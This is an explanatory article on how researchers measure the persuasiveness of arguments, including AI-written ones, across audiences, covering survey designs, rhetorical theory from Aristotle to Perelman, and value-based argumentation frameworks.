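# Measuring how persuasive AI-written arguments are to different kinds of people

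## What is measured when an argument persuades someone

Persuasion is the attempt to change what other people believe, intend or do by communicating with them. Researchers in rhetoric, psychology, political science and computer science study it. Some of them study arguments, meaning texts or speeches that give reasons for a claim, and how their success depends on who receives them. Since antiquity, teachers of rhetoric have told speakers to know their audience. Language models can now write a passable argument for almost any claim in seconds, so researchers can show many arguments to many people and record how they respond.

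*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, published by the AI company Anthropic in 2024, includes an argument by Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus that "emotional AI companions should be regulated". The argument focuses on unhealthy dependence, social withdrawal and poor mental health across society. A reader who has spent years working with isolated teenagers and cares most about protecting vulnerable people may well come away more in favor of regulation. A reader who cares most about adults' freedom to choose their own company, including software, may accept every factual point without changing their view. They may even become less supportive of regulation, because talk of dependence sounds to them like the usual excuse for interfering.

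Two people can read the same argument and only one of them may accept it. To test whether someone who knew their priorities could have predicted which one, a researcher needs a measure of acceptance and a description of the readers. A rater is anyone who reads or hears an argument and whose judgment or change of belief a researcher records. An audience model is any description of raters (their values, beliefs, traits or group) that someone uses to predict which arguments they will accept.

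### Asking before and after

In the before-and-after design, a rater states how far they agree with a claim, reads an argument for it, and states their agreement again. Belief change is the second answer minus the first. On a scale from 0 to 100, a rater who goes from 40 to 55 has a belief change of +15. Some studies use a seven-point scale instead. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) replaced the text with a live conversation. They averaged the answers to three 0–100 questions before the conversation and again after it, so that one careless answer would affect the result less.

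When a study includes arguments on both sides of a claim, the researchers also have to decide which direction of change counts as success. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) bases this on each rater's first answer. Raters who start at 50 or below hear the case for the claim, raters who start above 50 hear the case against, and movement toward the persuader's side counts as positive. A rater who drops from 70 to 60 after hearing the case against scores +10. This rule gives every rater at least half the scale to move through. However, supporters and opponents never hear the same argument, so a comparison between them can't separate the effect of the kind of rater from the effect of the kind of argument.

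Asking people whether an argument changed their mind works badly, though it is simpler and pollsters do it all the time. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) argues that people often respond to such questions by reporting their level of support rather than any change in it. In 2017 a poll asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct made them more or less likely to support Roy Moore, a candidate for the US Senate, and 29 percent answered "more likely". Hardly any of them can have liked him better because of the allegations. Graham and Coppock interpret the answer as meaning that they supported him anyway.

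### Why there has to be a control group

A rater's second answer can differ from the first for reasons unrelated to the argument. Answers are noisy. A rater who clicked 30 in a hurry but really stands nearer 40 will probably answer higher the next time, whatever they read in between. If the first answer also determines which side the persuader takes, this drift tends to count in the persuader's favor. Some raters also think the topic over between the two questions. The setting can affect answers too. Half of the twelve topics in *DeliberationBench* (2026) concerned how people and chatbots interact, so merely talking to a chatbot might have shifted views on them. The researchers therefore had a randomly chosen quarter of participants chat with the bot about travel.

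An argument's average effect is the mean belief shift it causes across all raters, which researchers calculate by subtracting the control group's mean shift from that of the raters who read the argument. Suppose raters who read the argument go from 50 to 58 on average, and raters who read something irrelevant go from 50 to 52. The average effect is 8 − 2 = 6 points. Studies use different controls. Hackenburg and colleagues used a chat with an AI about a neutral subject, and Anthropic used arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water.

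Graham and Coppock use potential outcomes to define the effect of information on attitudes. Each rater *i* has an attitude they would express after seeing the information, Y*ᵢ*(1), and one they would express without it, Y*ᵢ*(0). The effect on that rater is the difference between the two, but a researcher can observe only one. A rater's earlier answer is a reasonable but imperfect substitute for the missing one. Random assignment lets researchers estimate the average effect, but not the effect on each individual. An experiment can show that an argument raised agreement by an average of 6 points among nurses without showing that it did so for any particular nurse. This limits how directly anyone can check an audience model's predictions about single people.

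A control group also lets researchers skip the first question. Randomly assigned groups start out alike on average, so the gap between their final answers estimates the same effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) defines its persuasive effect this way, although its participants also answered beforehand. The main reason to ask twice is precision, since the first answer accounts for much of the disagreement that raters already had. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) cite a calculation that a study needs about 1,000 respondents if it asks once, and roughly 200 to 600 if it asks twice, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

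Asking twice may cause three problems, which Jordan and colleagues call priming, consistency and demand effects. The first question may set people thinking about particular considerations, they may want to stick to their first answer, or they may guess what the study is for and give the answer they think is wanted. The control group offers little protection against demand effects, because someone who has just chatted about travel has no persuader to please. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared the two designs and judged the worries largely unfounded. Jordan and colleagues, with far more respondents, found that asking twice slightly shrank the effects, but they still recommend it for most purposes. Asking twice is also useful for studying audiences, because the first answer records what each rater believed at the start,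 and raters can be sorted by that belief.

### Other measures that go by the name of persuasion

Many studies don't measure belief change. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) covers studies that counted different outcomes as persuasion, including attitude change, policy support, behavioral intention, compliance and perceived effectiveness. An argument can score high on one of these measures and low on another.

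Rated persuasiveness is how convincing a rater judges an argument to be, often on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who already agrees completely can rate an argument 7 without any change in belief, while someone irritated by it can rate it 3 and still end up ten points closer to its conclusion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, also notes that high ratings do not confirm that anyone's own stance changed. *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages* separates an overall judgment of a message's impact from judgments of its particular attributes, which a single rating blends. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), on chatbots that adapt to users' physiological signals, records a 1–7 rating and before-and-after attitudes as separate outcomes.

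What a study measures depends heavily on how it words the question to raters. Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, asked raters whether they would recommend an argument to a friend preparing a speech, "disregarding your own opinion on the topic". An argument's score is the share of raters who answer yes. They also showed raters pairs of arguments for the same side and asked which one "most people" would prefer. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) asks instead which text "you find more convincing". The "most people" wording has raters predict what others would prefer, which is sensible if the goal is one quality score per argument but works poorly for finding differences between audiences, because raters with unusual priorities have to set them aside. Both pairwise questions also show only which argument raters prefer, not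 how persuasive it is, so the preferred argument may not have changed anyone's mind.

A vote on who won a debate measures belief change even less directly. A single answer reflects both speakers, several arguments and the quality of the delivery, and a voter can say a side won while still thinking that side is wrong.

### Averages and groups

Suppose an experiment tests three arguments for regulating AI companions, and half the raters resemble the protection-first reader above and half the choice-first reader. Argument A is about harm to users. Argument B is that companies make these products hard to quit, so rules would give users their choice back. Argument C is about the privacy of conversations. The numbers are invented, and each is the belief change in points minus the control group's change.

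| Argument | Protection-first raters | Choice-first raters | Average effect | Group difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (harm) | +10 | −2 | +4 | +12 |
| B (choice) | −2 | +10 | +4 | −12 |
| C (privacy) | +4 | +4 | +4 | 0 |

The group difference is the average effect in one kind of rater minus the average effect in another. The three arguments have the same average effect across all raters. But a campaigner who sent A to the protection-first raters and B to the rest would gain 10 points in both groups, while one who sent each argument to the other group would lose 2 points in both.

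A difference between groups is not enough to justify sending them different arguments. Suppose argument D moves protection-first raters by 9 points and choice-first raters by 5, while argument E moves them by 6 and 2. Both arguments have a group difference of 4, but D works better for both groups, so there is no reason to send either group E. An audience model could predict these numbers correctly even if the only group difference it included was that protection-first raters are easier to move. *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022) makes a related distinction in a statistical model of debates that borrows from the mathematics of exam scoring. One parameter represents an argument's overall popularity, and another represents its polarity across audiences.

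Differences between groups also take more raters to measure. With two groups of equal size, each group's effect is estimated from half the raters, and the difference between the two estimates includes the error in both. Its standard error is twice that of the average effect, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many raters. A study large enough to detect an argument's average effect can easily be too small to detect how that effect differs between groups.

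The average effect also depends on who the raters are. If three quarters of them are protection-first, A's average effect rises to 7 points and B's falls to 1, even though neither text has changed. This matters to AI developers because they use human judgments to train and evaluate models. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that raters' prior beliefs, limited attention and biases can introduce systematic error into those judgments. A developer that rewarded belief change among mostly protection-first raters would be training its model to write like A. Conversations labeled with whether they changed someone's beliefs are sensitive because they could be used to train persuasion models, which is partly why Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts.

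### Sorting the raters

Demographics such as age, sex and education are the cheapest way to sort people, since survey companies usually have them already, but they are indirect. If older raters respond differently to an argument about companion apps, the reason may be something correlated with age, such as loneliness, unfamiliarity with the product, or politics.

Prior belief is more closely related to the argument, but using it creates an arithmetical problem. A rater who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 points, so supporters will seem harder to persuade than opponents even if both find the argument equally good. The two imagined readers differed in their values. A researcher has to measure values with a questionnaire or infer them from things people have said, and either method can get them wrong.

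Personality might matter because some dispositions make people receptive to certain appeals, or to persuasion in general. *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2017) profiles raters on personality and prior beliefs, then shows them arguments. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) uses a ten-part scale of susceptibility to persuasion. One part is need for cognition, the disposition to engage in effortful thinking. The study also grades people's expertise in physics, logic and probability from none to advanced. Unlike personality, expertise is specific to a subject, so a physicist may be a novice about companion apps.

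Whichever types of people a study compares, it matters a good deal whether the researchers chose those types before they saw the data. Hackenburg and colleagues named 14 demographic, political and psychological variables in advance and corrected for the number of tests. The correction is necessary because, with 14 independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 percent. If a researcher tries many more splits and reports only the striking ones, readers can't do this calculation.

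Types of people that researchers identify after seeing the results can still be real, and may be ones that nobody would have thought to list beforehand. But the reasoning is circular if researchers group together the raters whose views shifted most, call them "open-minded", and then conclude that open-minded raters shifted most. Traits measured after the argument carry a similar risk, since an argument about freedom may change how highly someone ranks freedom a minute later. To test whether a label predicts anything, researchers have to define it by something they can know before the argument, then try it on new raters whose answers weren't used to define it.

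## The audience in rhetorical theory

A description of an audience helps a speaker only if the speaker has it before the speech. Teachers of rhetoric have supplied such descriptions for well over two thousand years and explained why they should matter. They also worked out, without running experiments, what listeners must bring to an argument for it to persuade them.

### Aristotle's hearers

In his *Rhetoric*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle distinguished three means of persuasion: the speaker's character, the hearer's emotions, and the argument itself. He wrote that to master all three, a speaker must be able to reason logically, understand human character, and know what causes each emotion. Researchers have since tried to measure how much logic, emotion and credibility each contribute to persuasion.

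Aristotle's three means of persuasion, which are the speaker's character, the hearer's emotions and the argument itself, all depend on the hearer. Speakers win trust by seeming to have good sense, virtue and goodwill, but people disagree about what those qualities look like. Emotions depend on what the hearer believes. Aristotle analyzes anger as a response to a slight against oneself or something one values, so a speaker can provoke it by giving reasons to think that a slight took place. A listener who sees no slight will not become angry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric*, scholars have read this account as an early version of the view that emotions rest on judgments.

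The argument usually takes the form of an enthymeme, which Aristotle called the orator's kind of demonstration and generally the most effective means of persuasion. An enthymeme is a short deduction from premises the audience already accepts, and the speaker can leave out the obvious ones because listeners will supply them. For example, a speaker can show that the athlete Dorieus won a contest with a crown as its prize just by saying that he won at Olympia, because everyone in Aristotle's audience knew the Olympic prize was a crown. Later logic textbooks made the missing premise part of the definition, though Aristotle seems to have seen leaving it out more as good practice.

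Leaving a premise out also carries a risk. "She has sat in parliament for thirty years, so vote for her" persuades a listener who assumes that experience makes a good legislator. Another listener may assume that thirty years of politics would corrupt anyone, and vote for her opponent. A researcher couldn't predict the two responses from the text alone, and would have to know which unstated premise each listener adds.

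Aristotle sorted listeners by age and fortune. He described the young as having strong desires that soon pass and hating to be slighted, and the old as distrustful, small-minded and driven by profit. He thought people in the prime of life avoid both extremes. He also believed wealth gives a person the character of a lucky fool. He thought speakers should adapt to their listeners' character because people like speeches that reflect it.

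These are stereotypes, and Aristotle offers little evidence for them, relying instead on his readers to recognize the types. They are also too general to support very specific predictions. A speaker who knows that old men are distrustful still can't predict whether a particular old man will accept an argument for raising harbor taxes.

### What an argument has to start from

Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca, working in Belgium, developed the most detailed modern theory of audiences. In 1944 Perelman, a philosopher, finished a study of justice in which he concluded that value judgments have no logical basis. He couldn't accept this, because it would put law, politics and ethics beyond the reach of reason. He and Olbrechts-Tyteca began collecting arguments from advertisements, political speeches, court cases and works of philosophy to see how people actually justify their choices.

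*The New Rhetoric* (Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca, 1969; first published in French in 1958) begins by contrasting argument with formal proof. A logician can choose any axioms without anyone's consent, but a person who argues seeks adherence, the book's term for a listener's attachment to a claim. Adherence comes in degrees, and a speaker may argue to strengthen it where it already exists. A funeral speech, for example, praises values that nobody present disputes, so that those values will hold up better when they later conflict with other values.

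When an argument aims at action, Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca judge adherence by the obstacles people overcome and the sacrifices they make, whatever probability they assign to the claim, so degrees of adherence are not quite the same as points on a belief scale. Their example is the Athenian orator Demosthenes, who spent much of his effort on citizens who had already voted to resist Philip of Macedon but had done very little about it. Those citizens would probably have scored well above 50 on a question about whether Athens should fight. A study that records only belief change does not measure whether an argument makes people more willing to act.

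Because listeners can refuse to agree, an argument must begin from things they already accept. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca divide these starting points into those about what is real and those about what is preferable. The first class includes facts, larger systems of truths such as scientific theories or religious doctrines, and presumptions, such as that people generally tell the truth or that events will take their normal course. The second includes values, rankings of values, and general rules of preference such as "more is better".

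In an argument, a fact is whatever nobody in the audience disputes. Once a listener seriously challenges it, the speaker has to argue for it and can no longer use it as a starting point. Presumptions are even less secure, because what counts as normal depends on which group of people or events the listener has in mind, and speakers and listeners hardly ever specify the group.

How an audience ranks its values matters more than which values it holds. Most audiences approve of both justice and usefulness, and they differ mainly in which one they would give up when they can't have both. Researchers in formal argumentation later turned this part of the theory into a mathematical model, in which an audience is an ordering of values.

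Listeners who accept an argument's premises may still reject its conclusion, because they also have to accept the step from one to the other. They may also object that the speaker chose the premises one-sidedly or worded them in a slanted way.

### One argument before two audiences

Suppose a councillor wants to close the street outside a primary school to cars for an hour each morning. She argues that cars have hit two children there in three years, that a closure would keep cars away at the dangerous time, and that children's safety is worth more than an hour's trade. She presents this argument to the parents on Monday and to the street's shop owners on Tuesday.

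| What the argument takes for granted | Kind of premise | Parents | Shopkeepers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars hit two children there in three years | Fact | Accept | Accept |
| Drivers will obey the closure | Presumption | Accept | Accept |
| Children's safety is important | Value | Accept | Accept |
| Reducing this risk is worth an hour's trade | Ranking of values | Accept | Reject |

The shopkeepers care about children, and they agree with the councillor about almost everything. They oppose the closure because they think the loss of their morning customers outweighs a small reduction in risk. A questionnaire covering only which values people hold would show no difference between the two groups.

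Suppose she tries to strengthen her case by adding that drivers will soon get used to other routes. This delights the parents, but the shopkeepers conclude that their customers will get used to other shops. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca warn against this mistake. They point out that a speaker who recommends a measure because it will reduce social tension gives everyone who would like to see disturbances a reason to oppose it. Speakers may make this mistake because they don't know the audience, or because they are passionate and tend to assume that the arguments that persuaded them will persuade everybody else.

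If the councillor knew the shopkeepers better, she might instead argue from the premise that parents who walk their children to school pass the shop windows, while parents who drive don't stop. The shopkeepers could then accept the closure without changing how they rank safety and trade. An argument that fits an audience's ranking may therefore work where an attempt to change the ranking would fail.

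On Wednesday both groups come to the council meeting. An opponent points out that she promised the parents less traffic and the shopkeepers more customers. The two promises may be compatible, but now she has to explain how. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca observe that arguments fitted to one audience are weak in this way, because an opponent can set them against each other or repeat them to people who were never meant to hear them.

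A single listener can also be a mixed audience. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca cite Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy*, in which Tristram's father argues with his wife over a midwife, in turn like a Christian, a heathen, a husband, a father and a patriot. They also note that a passionately biased person may become fair-minded on a jury, and that politicians see things differently once they are in government. Similarly, a shopkeeper with a child at the local school may answer a councillor differently in the shop than at the school gate. An audience model that gives each person one fixed label would miss that difference.

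### Persuading and convincing

Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca call an argument persuasive if it is presented as valid only for a particular audience, meaning an actual group with its own starting points. They call it convincing if it is presented as one that every rational being would accept, and they call this wider group the universal audience. Because the two terms describe how widely an argument is supposed to hold, a convincing argument needn't change beliefs more than a persuasive one, and it may not change them at all.

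Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca write that the agreement of the universal audience is a matter of right, not of fact. Philosophers know that few people will read their books, but they think that anyone who understands their reasons ought to accept their conclusions. Even a very large survey could not confirm this, because it would only show how many people do accept them.

Speakers construct both the particular and the universal audience in their own minds. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca define an audience as the people a speaker wants to influence, who may not be the people in the room. Someone giving a newspaper interview is addressing its readers more than the journalist, and a government spokesman may have given up on persuading the opposition before he speaks. Speakers build the universal audience from what they know of other people, ignoring the disagreements they are aware of. Scientists,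 for example, tend to treat their fellow specialists as the universal audience because they assume that anyone with the same training and information would reach the same conclusions.

Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca suggest that listeners also distinguish persuading from convincing by imagining how other audiences would receive the argument. Raters do much the same when they answer Toledo and colleagues' question about which argument most people would prefer.

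### Is a good argument just one that works?

The Dutch argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst objected that this theory makes the soundness of an argument depend on who is listening. An appeal to the shopkeepers' horoscopes would then be a sound argument for closing the street, if enough of them believed in astrology. Tindale (2006), in *Perelman, Informal Logic and the Historicity of Reason*, describes the charge as one of extreme relativism, with standards that vary from one arguer to the next.

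Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca also write that we should consider the quality of the minds an argument has convinced when we judge its worth. This brings standards back in, but someone then has to decide which minds are good.

Tindale finds a better reply near the end of their book, in their rule of justice, which says to treat like cases alike. They propose that people judge an argument's strength by this rule, so that what convinced people in one situation should seem convincing in similar ones. Audiences can challenge the standards they inherit from earlier cases, or argue that a new case is different, but they can't simply ignore those standards. A shopkeeper who would reject a tax inspector's decision because it was based on a horoscope can't consistently accept a horoscope as a reason to close the street.

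This answers the charge that any argument an audience accepts counts as a good one. It doesn't supply a standard that holds for all communities, and Tindale doesn't claim that it does. He compares reason to science as the historian Thomas Kuhn described it, with the community of scientists as the only judge of what counts as an achievement. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst could fairly answer that a community of astrologers may apply its rules consistently for centuries without that making its arguments good.

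Predicting which arguments people will accept doesn't require settling this dispute, because bad arguments can also persuade people. The objection becomes serious when someone treats raters' approval as evidence that an argument is good.

### Who belongs to the universal audience?

Critics have doubted that the universal audience is a useful concept, though it seems to offer a way out of relativism. *Perelman's Universal Audience* (2002) takes the problem from the American philosopher James Crosswhite. If a speaker removes everything that belongs to a particular culture, the imagined audience is too abstract to judge anything. But if some of that content stays, the speaker is imagining just another particular audience, quite possibly a flattering version of themselves.

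Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca concede much of this. They cite the sociologist Vilfredo Pareto's remark that appeals to universal agreement often generalize one person's intuition. They also admit that a speaker can always dismiss those who disagree as stupid or abnormal, unless there are too many of them. Ede (1981), in *Rhetoric Versus Philosophy*, suggested that Perelman may never have freed himself from the rationalist view of argument he had set out to replace.

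Crosswhite answers by distinguishing fact from right. The claim is that all of humanity ought to agree, not that it does, so finding people who disagree does not refute it. But *Perelman's Universal Audience* points out a political problem with limiting the universal audience to people able to follow a complex argument, which is that it shrinks to an educated elite. The paper proposes that speakers use the idea in two ways. Laws and declarations present a norm as though every rational person had agreed to it. Critics of the norm can then appeal to the conscience of any ordinary human being.

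The paper's example is an open letter from a victim of Augusto Pinochet's regime in Chile to Jack Straw, then British Home Secretary. Britain's Law Lords had decided in 1999 that Pinochet could not face charges there for torture committed before 1988. The victim, who was tortured before then, concedes the legal point but adds, "It was before 1988, yes, but it was pure horror". The letter appeals to what any human being would feel, which lawyers have no special authority to judge. The paper doesn't test whether everyone would in fact feel it.

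Tindale roots the universal audience in a particular, actual one, where it represents that audience's own power of reason. The councillor would ask which of her arguments the shopkeepers would still accept at their most fair-minded. This gives the idea some content because it starts from real people and their beliefs. But the councillor may still mistake agreement with her for fair-mindedness. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca's remedy is that audiences judge one another. She can try the argument on people she hadn't thought of, such as bus drivers or the residents of the next street, and find out whether she had been relying on a prejudice that her first listeners shared.

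### Claims that evidence could contradict

Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca did not want to settle these questions by experiment. They knew that American psychologists were testing different arguments on different audiences, and they found the work undeniably interesting. But they held that someone had to analyze the structure of arguments first, and that experiments couldn't establish the value of reasoning in law or philosophy. Even if they were right about value, experiments can test what their theory implies about what people will accept.

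If arguments work by starting from what listeners already accept, raters who accept an argument's premises should move toward its conclusion more often than raters who reject them. To test this, researchers would have to ask about the premises before showing the argument. They would also have to compare raters with similar prior beliefs about the conclusion, because people who already favor a conclusion tend to accept premises that support it.

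The theory also implies that how people rank their values should be a better predictor of whether they accept an argument than a list of those values. A researcher could ask the parents and shopkeepers to tick the values they hold, then to choose between those values when they conflict, and test which answers better predict support for the closure. If the ticked values predicted support just as well as the choices, Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca would be wrong about what distinguishes one audience from another.

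Finally, speakers can misjudge their audience, and some know very little about it. The Canadian philosopher Trudy Govier pointed out that writers for the mass media address strangers whose views they can't know or predict, and concluded that thinking about the audience does little to help decide which premises are acceptable. She would rely instead on standards such as common knowledge and reliable testimony. Tindale replied that common knowledge always belongs to particular people, and that even a newspaper columnist shares a background with her readers.

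Researchers can measure how much that background helps. They could ask writers to predict which of several arguments will work best on each group, then compare the predictions with the groups' actual belief change. The predictions would have to be more accurate than simply guessing that the argument with the largest average effect will work best on every group.

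## Formal models of which audience accepts which argument

Computer scientists have built models that take a set of conflicting arguments and a description of a listener, and calculate which arguments that listener will accept. Some models describe the listener by how they rank their values, an idea from Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca. Others use how strongly the listener believes each argument.

### Argument graphs

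In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung showed how to work out which arguments survive a dispute without examining their content. His method needs only an argument graph, which is a set of arguments with arrows showing which argument attacks which. Take three arguments about traffic:

- A: drivers should be allowed into the city centre.
- B: cars injure pedestrians.
- C: keeping cars out would close shops.

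Argument B attacks argument A, and argument C attacks B. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider, 2011) describes a labeling procedure for graphs like this one, where the attacks never form a loop. An argument is IN if it has no attackers or if all its attackers are OUT, and it is OUT if at least one of its attackers is IN. Nothing attacks C, so C is IN, which makes B OUT. B is A's only attacker, so A is IN.

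The arguments labeled IN make up the grounded extension. If two arguments attack each other, the procedure can't label either, so the grounded extension contains neither. Dung also defined more permissive sets called preferred extensions. A preferred extension contains no arguments that attack each other, answers every attack from outside, and is as large as those conditions allow. Two arguments that attack each other produce two preferred extensions, with one argument in each. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, point out that having two preferred extensions doesn't help much with a dilemma, because a person may choose either side but has no reason to prefer one.

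An argument graph also gives the same answer for everyone. That suits the purpose of *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026), which uses such graphs to help language models decide between conflicting claims. But a graph alone can't model how audiences differ, because it predicts that every reader will accept A and C and reject B.

### Ranking the values

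Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, added values to the graph in 2002. *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* gives the example of two people who disagree about raising income tax because one ranks equality above rewarding enterprise and the other does the reverse.

A value-based argumentation framework has five parts: a set of arguments, the attacks between them, a set of values, a map from each argument to the one value it promotes, and a ranking of those values, which represents the audience. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's, so attacks between arguments that promote the same value always succeed. To find out which arguments an audience accepts, a researcher deletes the failed attacks and labels the remaining graph as before.

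This gives a single answer for each strict ordering of the values, as long as no loop of attacks stays within one value. In any other loop, at least one argument attacks an argument with a higher-ranked value. That attack fails, which breaks the loop.

Suppose A promotes liberty, B safety and C trade. There are six ways to rank the three values.

| Value ordering, highest first | B's attack on A | C's attack on B | Accepted |
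|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty, safety, trade | Fails | Fails | A, B, C |
| Liberty, trade, safety | Fails | Succeeds | A, C |
| Safety, liberty, trade | Succeeds | Fails | B, C |
| Safety, trade, liberty | Succeeds | Fails | B, C |
| Trade, liberty, safety | Fails | Succeeds | A, C |
| Trade, safety, liberty | Succeeds | Succeeds | A, C |

Raters accept C under all six orderings, A under the four that don't rank safety first, and B under three. Raters with the first ordering accept both A and B because they think the danger to pedestrians is a good reason to keep cars out, but not good enough to override liberty. Raters with the last ordering care more about safety than liberty, so B alone would have made them reject A, but they accept A because C defeats B.

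An argument is objectively acceptable if audiences with every possible ordering accept it, and subjectively acceptable if audiences with at least one ordering do. C is objectively acceptable, while A and B are only subjectively acceptable. Subjective acceptability is a weak requirement. In an example from Kim and colleagues, all six arguments about a city development project are subjectively acceptable, even though several attack each other.

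### From orderings to predictions

If 30 percent of raters put safety first, the model predicts that the other 70 percent will accept A, whatever they rank second. Four of the six orderings lead to accepting A, but this would imply 67 percent acceptance only if all six were equally common.

A researcher who knows that 30 percent of raters put safety first can infer much less about B. Raters accept B if they rank safety above trade, and anywhere from none to all of the other 70 percent may do so, so the share who accept B could be anywhere from 30 to 100 percent. Dunne and Bench-Capon, in *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems*, call two values a critical pair for an argument if some audiences accept it when the values are ranked one way and no audience accepts it when they are ranked the other way. Safety and trade are a critical pair for B, so a researcher interested only in B could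 ask each rater just whether they rank safety above trade. A has no critical pair, because raters who rank safety above liberty can still accept A if they rank trade above safety.

The model predicts which raters will accept A as well as how many, so finding that exactly 70 percent accepted it would be only weak evidence for the model. The total would also be 70 percent if 30 percent of safety-first raters and 30 percent of everyone else rejected A, but then knowing a rater's value ordering would not help predict whether they accepted it.

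The model also predicts how hearing a new argument changes beliefs. Suppose raters have heard A and B but haven't thought of C. Only those who rank liberty above safety will accept A. Once they all hear C, the model predicts that only raters who rank trade first, safety second and liberty third will newly accept A. If C persuaded many safety-first raters to let drivers in, the model would be wrong about them.

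A trade-first shop owner presumably knows that cars injure pedestrians, so rejecting B has to mean denying that the injuries are a sufficient reason to keep cars out. If a questionnaire asked raters whether they agreed that "cars injure pedestrians", nearly all of them would say yes, which would appear to refute the model.

Bench-Capon lets purely factual arguments defeat any other argument, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon get the same result by giving them the value "truth", which every audience must rank first. They argue that people may shape the future to suit their preferences, but that treating the past or present that way is wishful thinking. Suppose a survey finds that shops gain customers when cars stay out. This defeats C for everyone, and A then survives only for raters who rank liberty above safety. The rule is sensible advice for a reasoner, but it may fail as a prediction, because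 a shop owner who dreads losing trade may not believe the survey.

### Arguments that survive every ordering

An argument can be objectively acceptable even though other arguments attack it. In a well-known case from legal philosophy, Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin and can save his life only by taking some from the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. Dunne and Bench-Capon model the dispute with four arguments:

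- Danger (life): Hal should not take the insulin, because he may endanger Carla.
- Need (life): Hal may take it, because otherwise he will die, while the threat to Carla is only potential.
- Ownership (property): Hal must not take it, because it belongs to Carla.
- Replacement (property): Hal must replace it after the emergency.

Need attacks both Danger and Replacement, Ownership attacks Need, and Replacement attacks Ownership. If an audience ranks life first, Ownership's attack on Need fails and Need defeats Danger and Replacement, so the audience accepts Need and Ownership. If it ranks property first, Need's attack on Replacement fails, so Replacement defeats Ownership and the audience again accepts Need. Both audiences should therefore agree that Hal may take the insulin, but they disagree about whether he must replace it.

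Bench-Capon had earlier analyzed the same case with six arguments and found instead that Hal must compensate Carla under both orderings. One of the six was that Hal endangers Carla by using up insulin she may need. If Carla were a pharmacist who did not need insulin, this argument would not apply, and whether Hal owed her anything would again depend on the ordering. So "acceptable to every audience" means only every audience that considers exactly the arguments the modeler chose. The *Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework* (2023) reduces the modeler's freedom slightly by using fixed principles to derive the attacks from the arguments' claims.

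### How hard it is to check every audience

For one ordering, the number of steps in the calculation grows only in proportion to the number of arguments and attacks. But *k* values have *k*! strict orderings, which is 6 for three values and 3,628,800 for ten. Dunne and Bench-Capon proved that deciding whether an argument is subjectively acceptable is NP-complete. Checking a suitable ordering is quick, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Deciding whether an argument is objectively acceptable is co-NP-complete. A single ordering that leads to rejection shows that the argument is not objectively acceptable, but showing that it is requires ruling out every such ordering.

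They proved the first result by turning logic puzzles into arguments. Each true-or-false variable becomes a loop of four arguments that alternate between two values, and ranking one value above the other sets the variable to true or false. Each condition becomes an argument that attacks a target argument, and any setting of the variables that meets the condition defeats this attacker. An ordering of the values under which the target survives gives a solution to the puzzle, so a fast test for subjective acceptability would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

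Dunne's *Tractability in Value-based Argumentation* notes that both problems remain hard to solve efficiently even under severe limits on the graph's structure. Kim and colleagues showed that they stay hard when no value has more than two arguments and only one attack connects arguments with the same value. They become easy if no value has more than two arguments and the arguments also split into two groups with attacks only between the groups. For harder cases, Dunne's *Propositional Encodings of Value-based Argumentation Questions* translates subjective acceptance into a logical formula, so that researchers can use existing software for such formulas.

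Researchers can still predict how raters will respond. A researcher with 500 raters has at most 500 orderings of values to check, and each check is quick. For a small graph, a modern computer could check all the orderings of ten values, although Kim and colleagues call this impractical. Checking all the orderings of twenty values, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, would be impractical. The difficulty mainly affects campaigners who want to know whether every conceivable audience would accept an argument.

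### One verdict for a group

A jury or committee may need a single verdict from members who rank values differently. Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019), in *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, compare two ways of reaching it. The group can combine its members' rankings and apply the result to the graph, or it can vote on each attack separately and keep those that a majority thinks succeed. In their example, three experts discuss a ban on diesel cars. To combine the rankings, the researchers give each value one point for every value an expert ranks below it. The totals are 7 for economic viability, 5 for social fairness, 4 for environmental responsibility and 2 for infrastructure efficiency. Voting on the attacks happens to produce the same graph.

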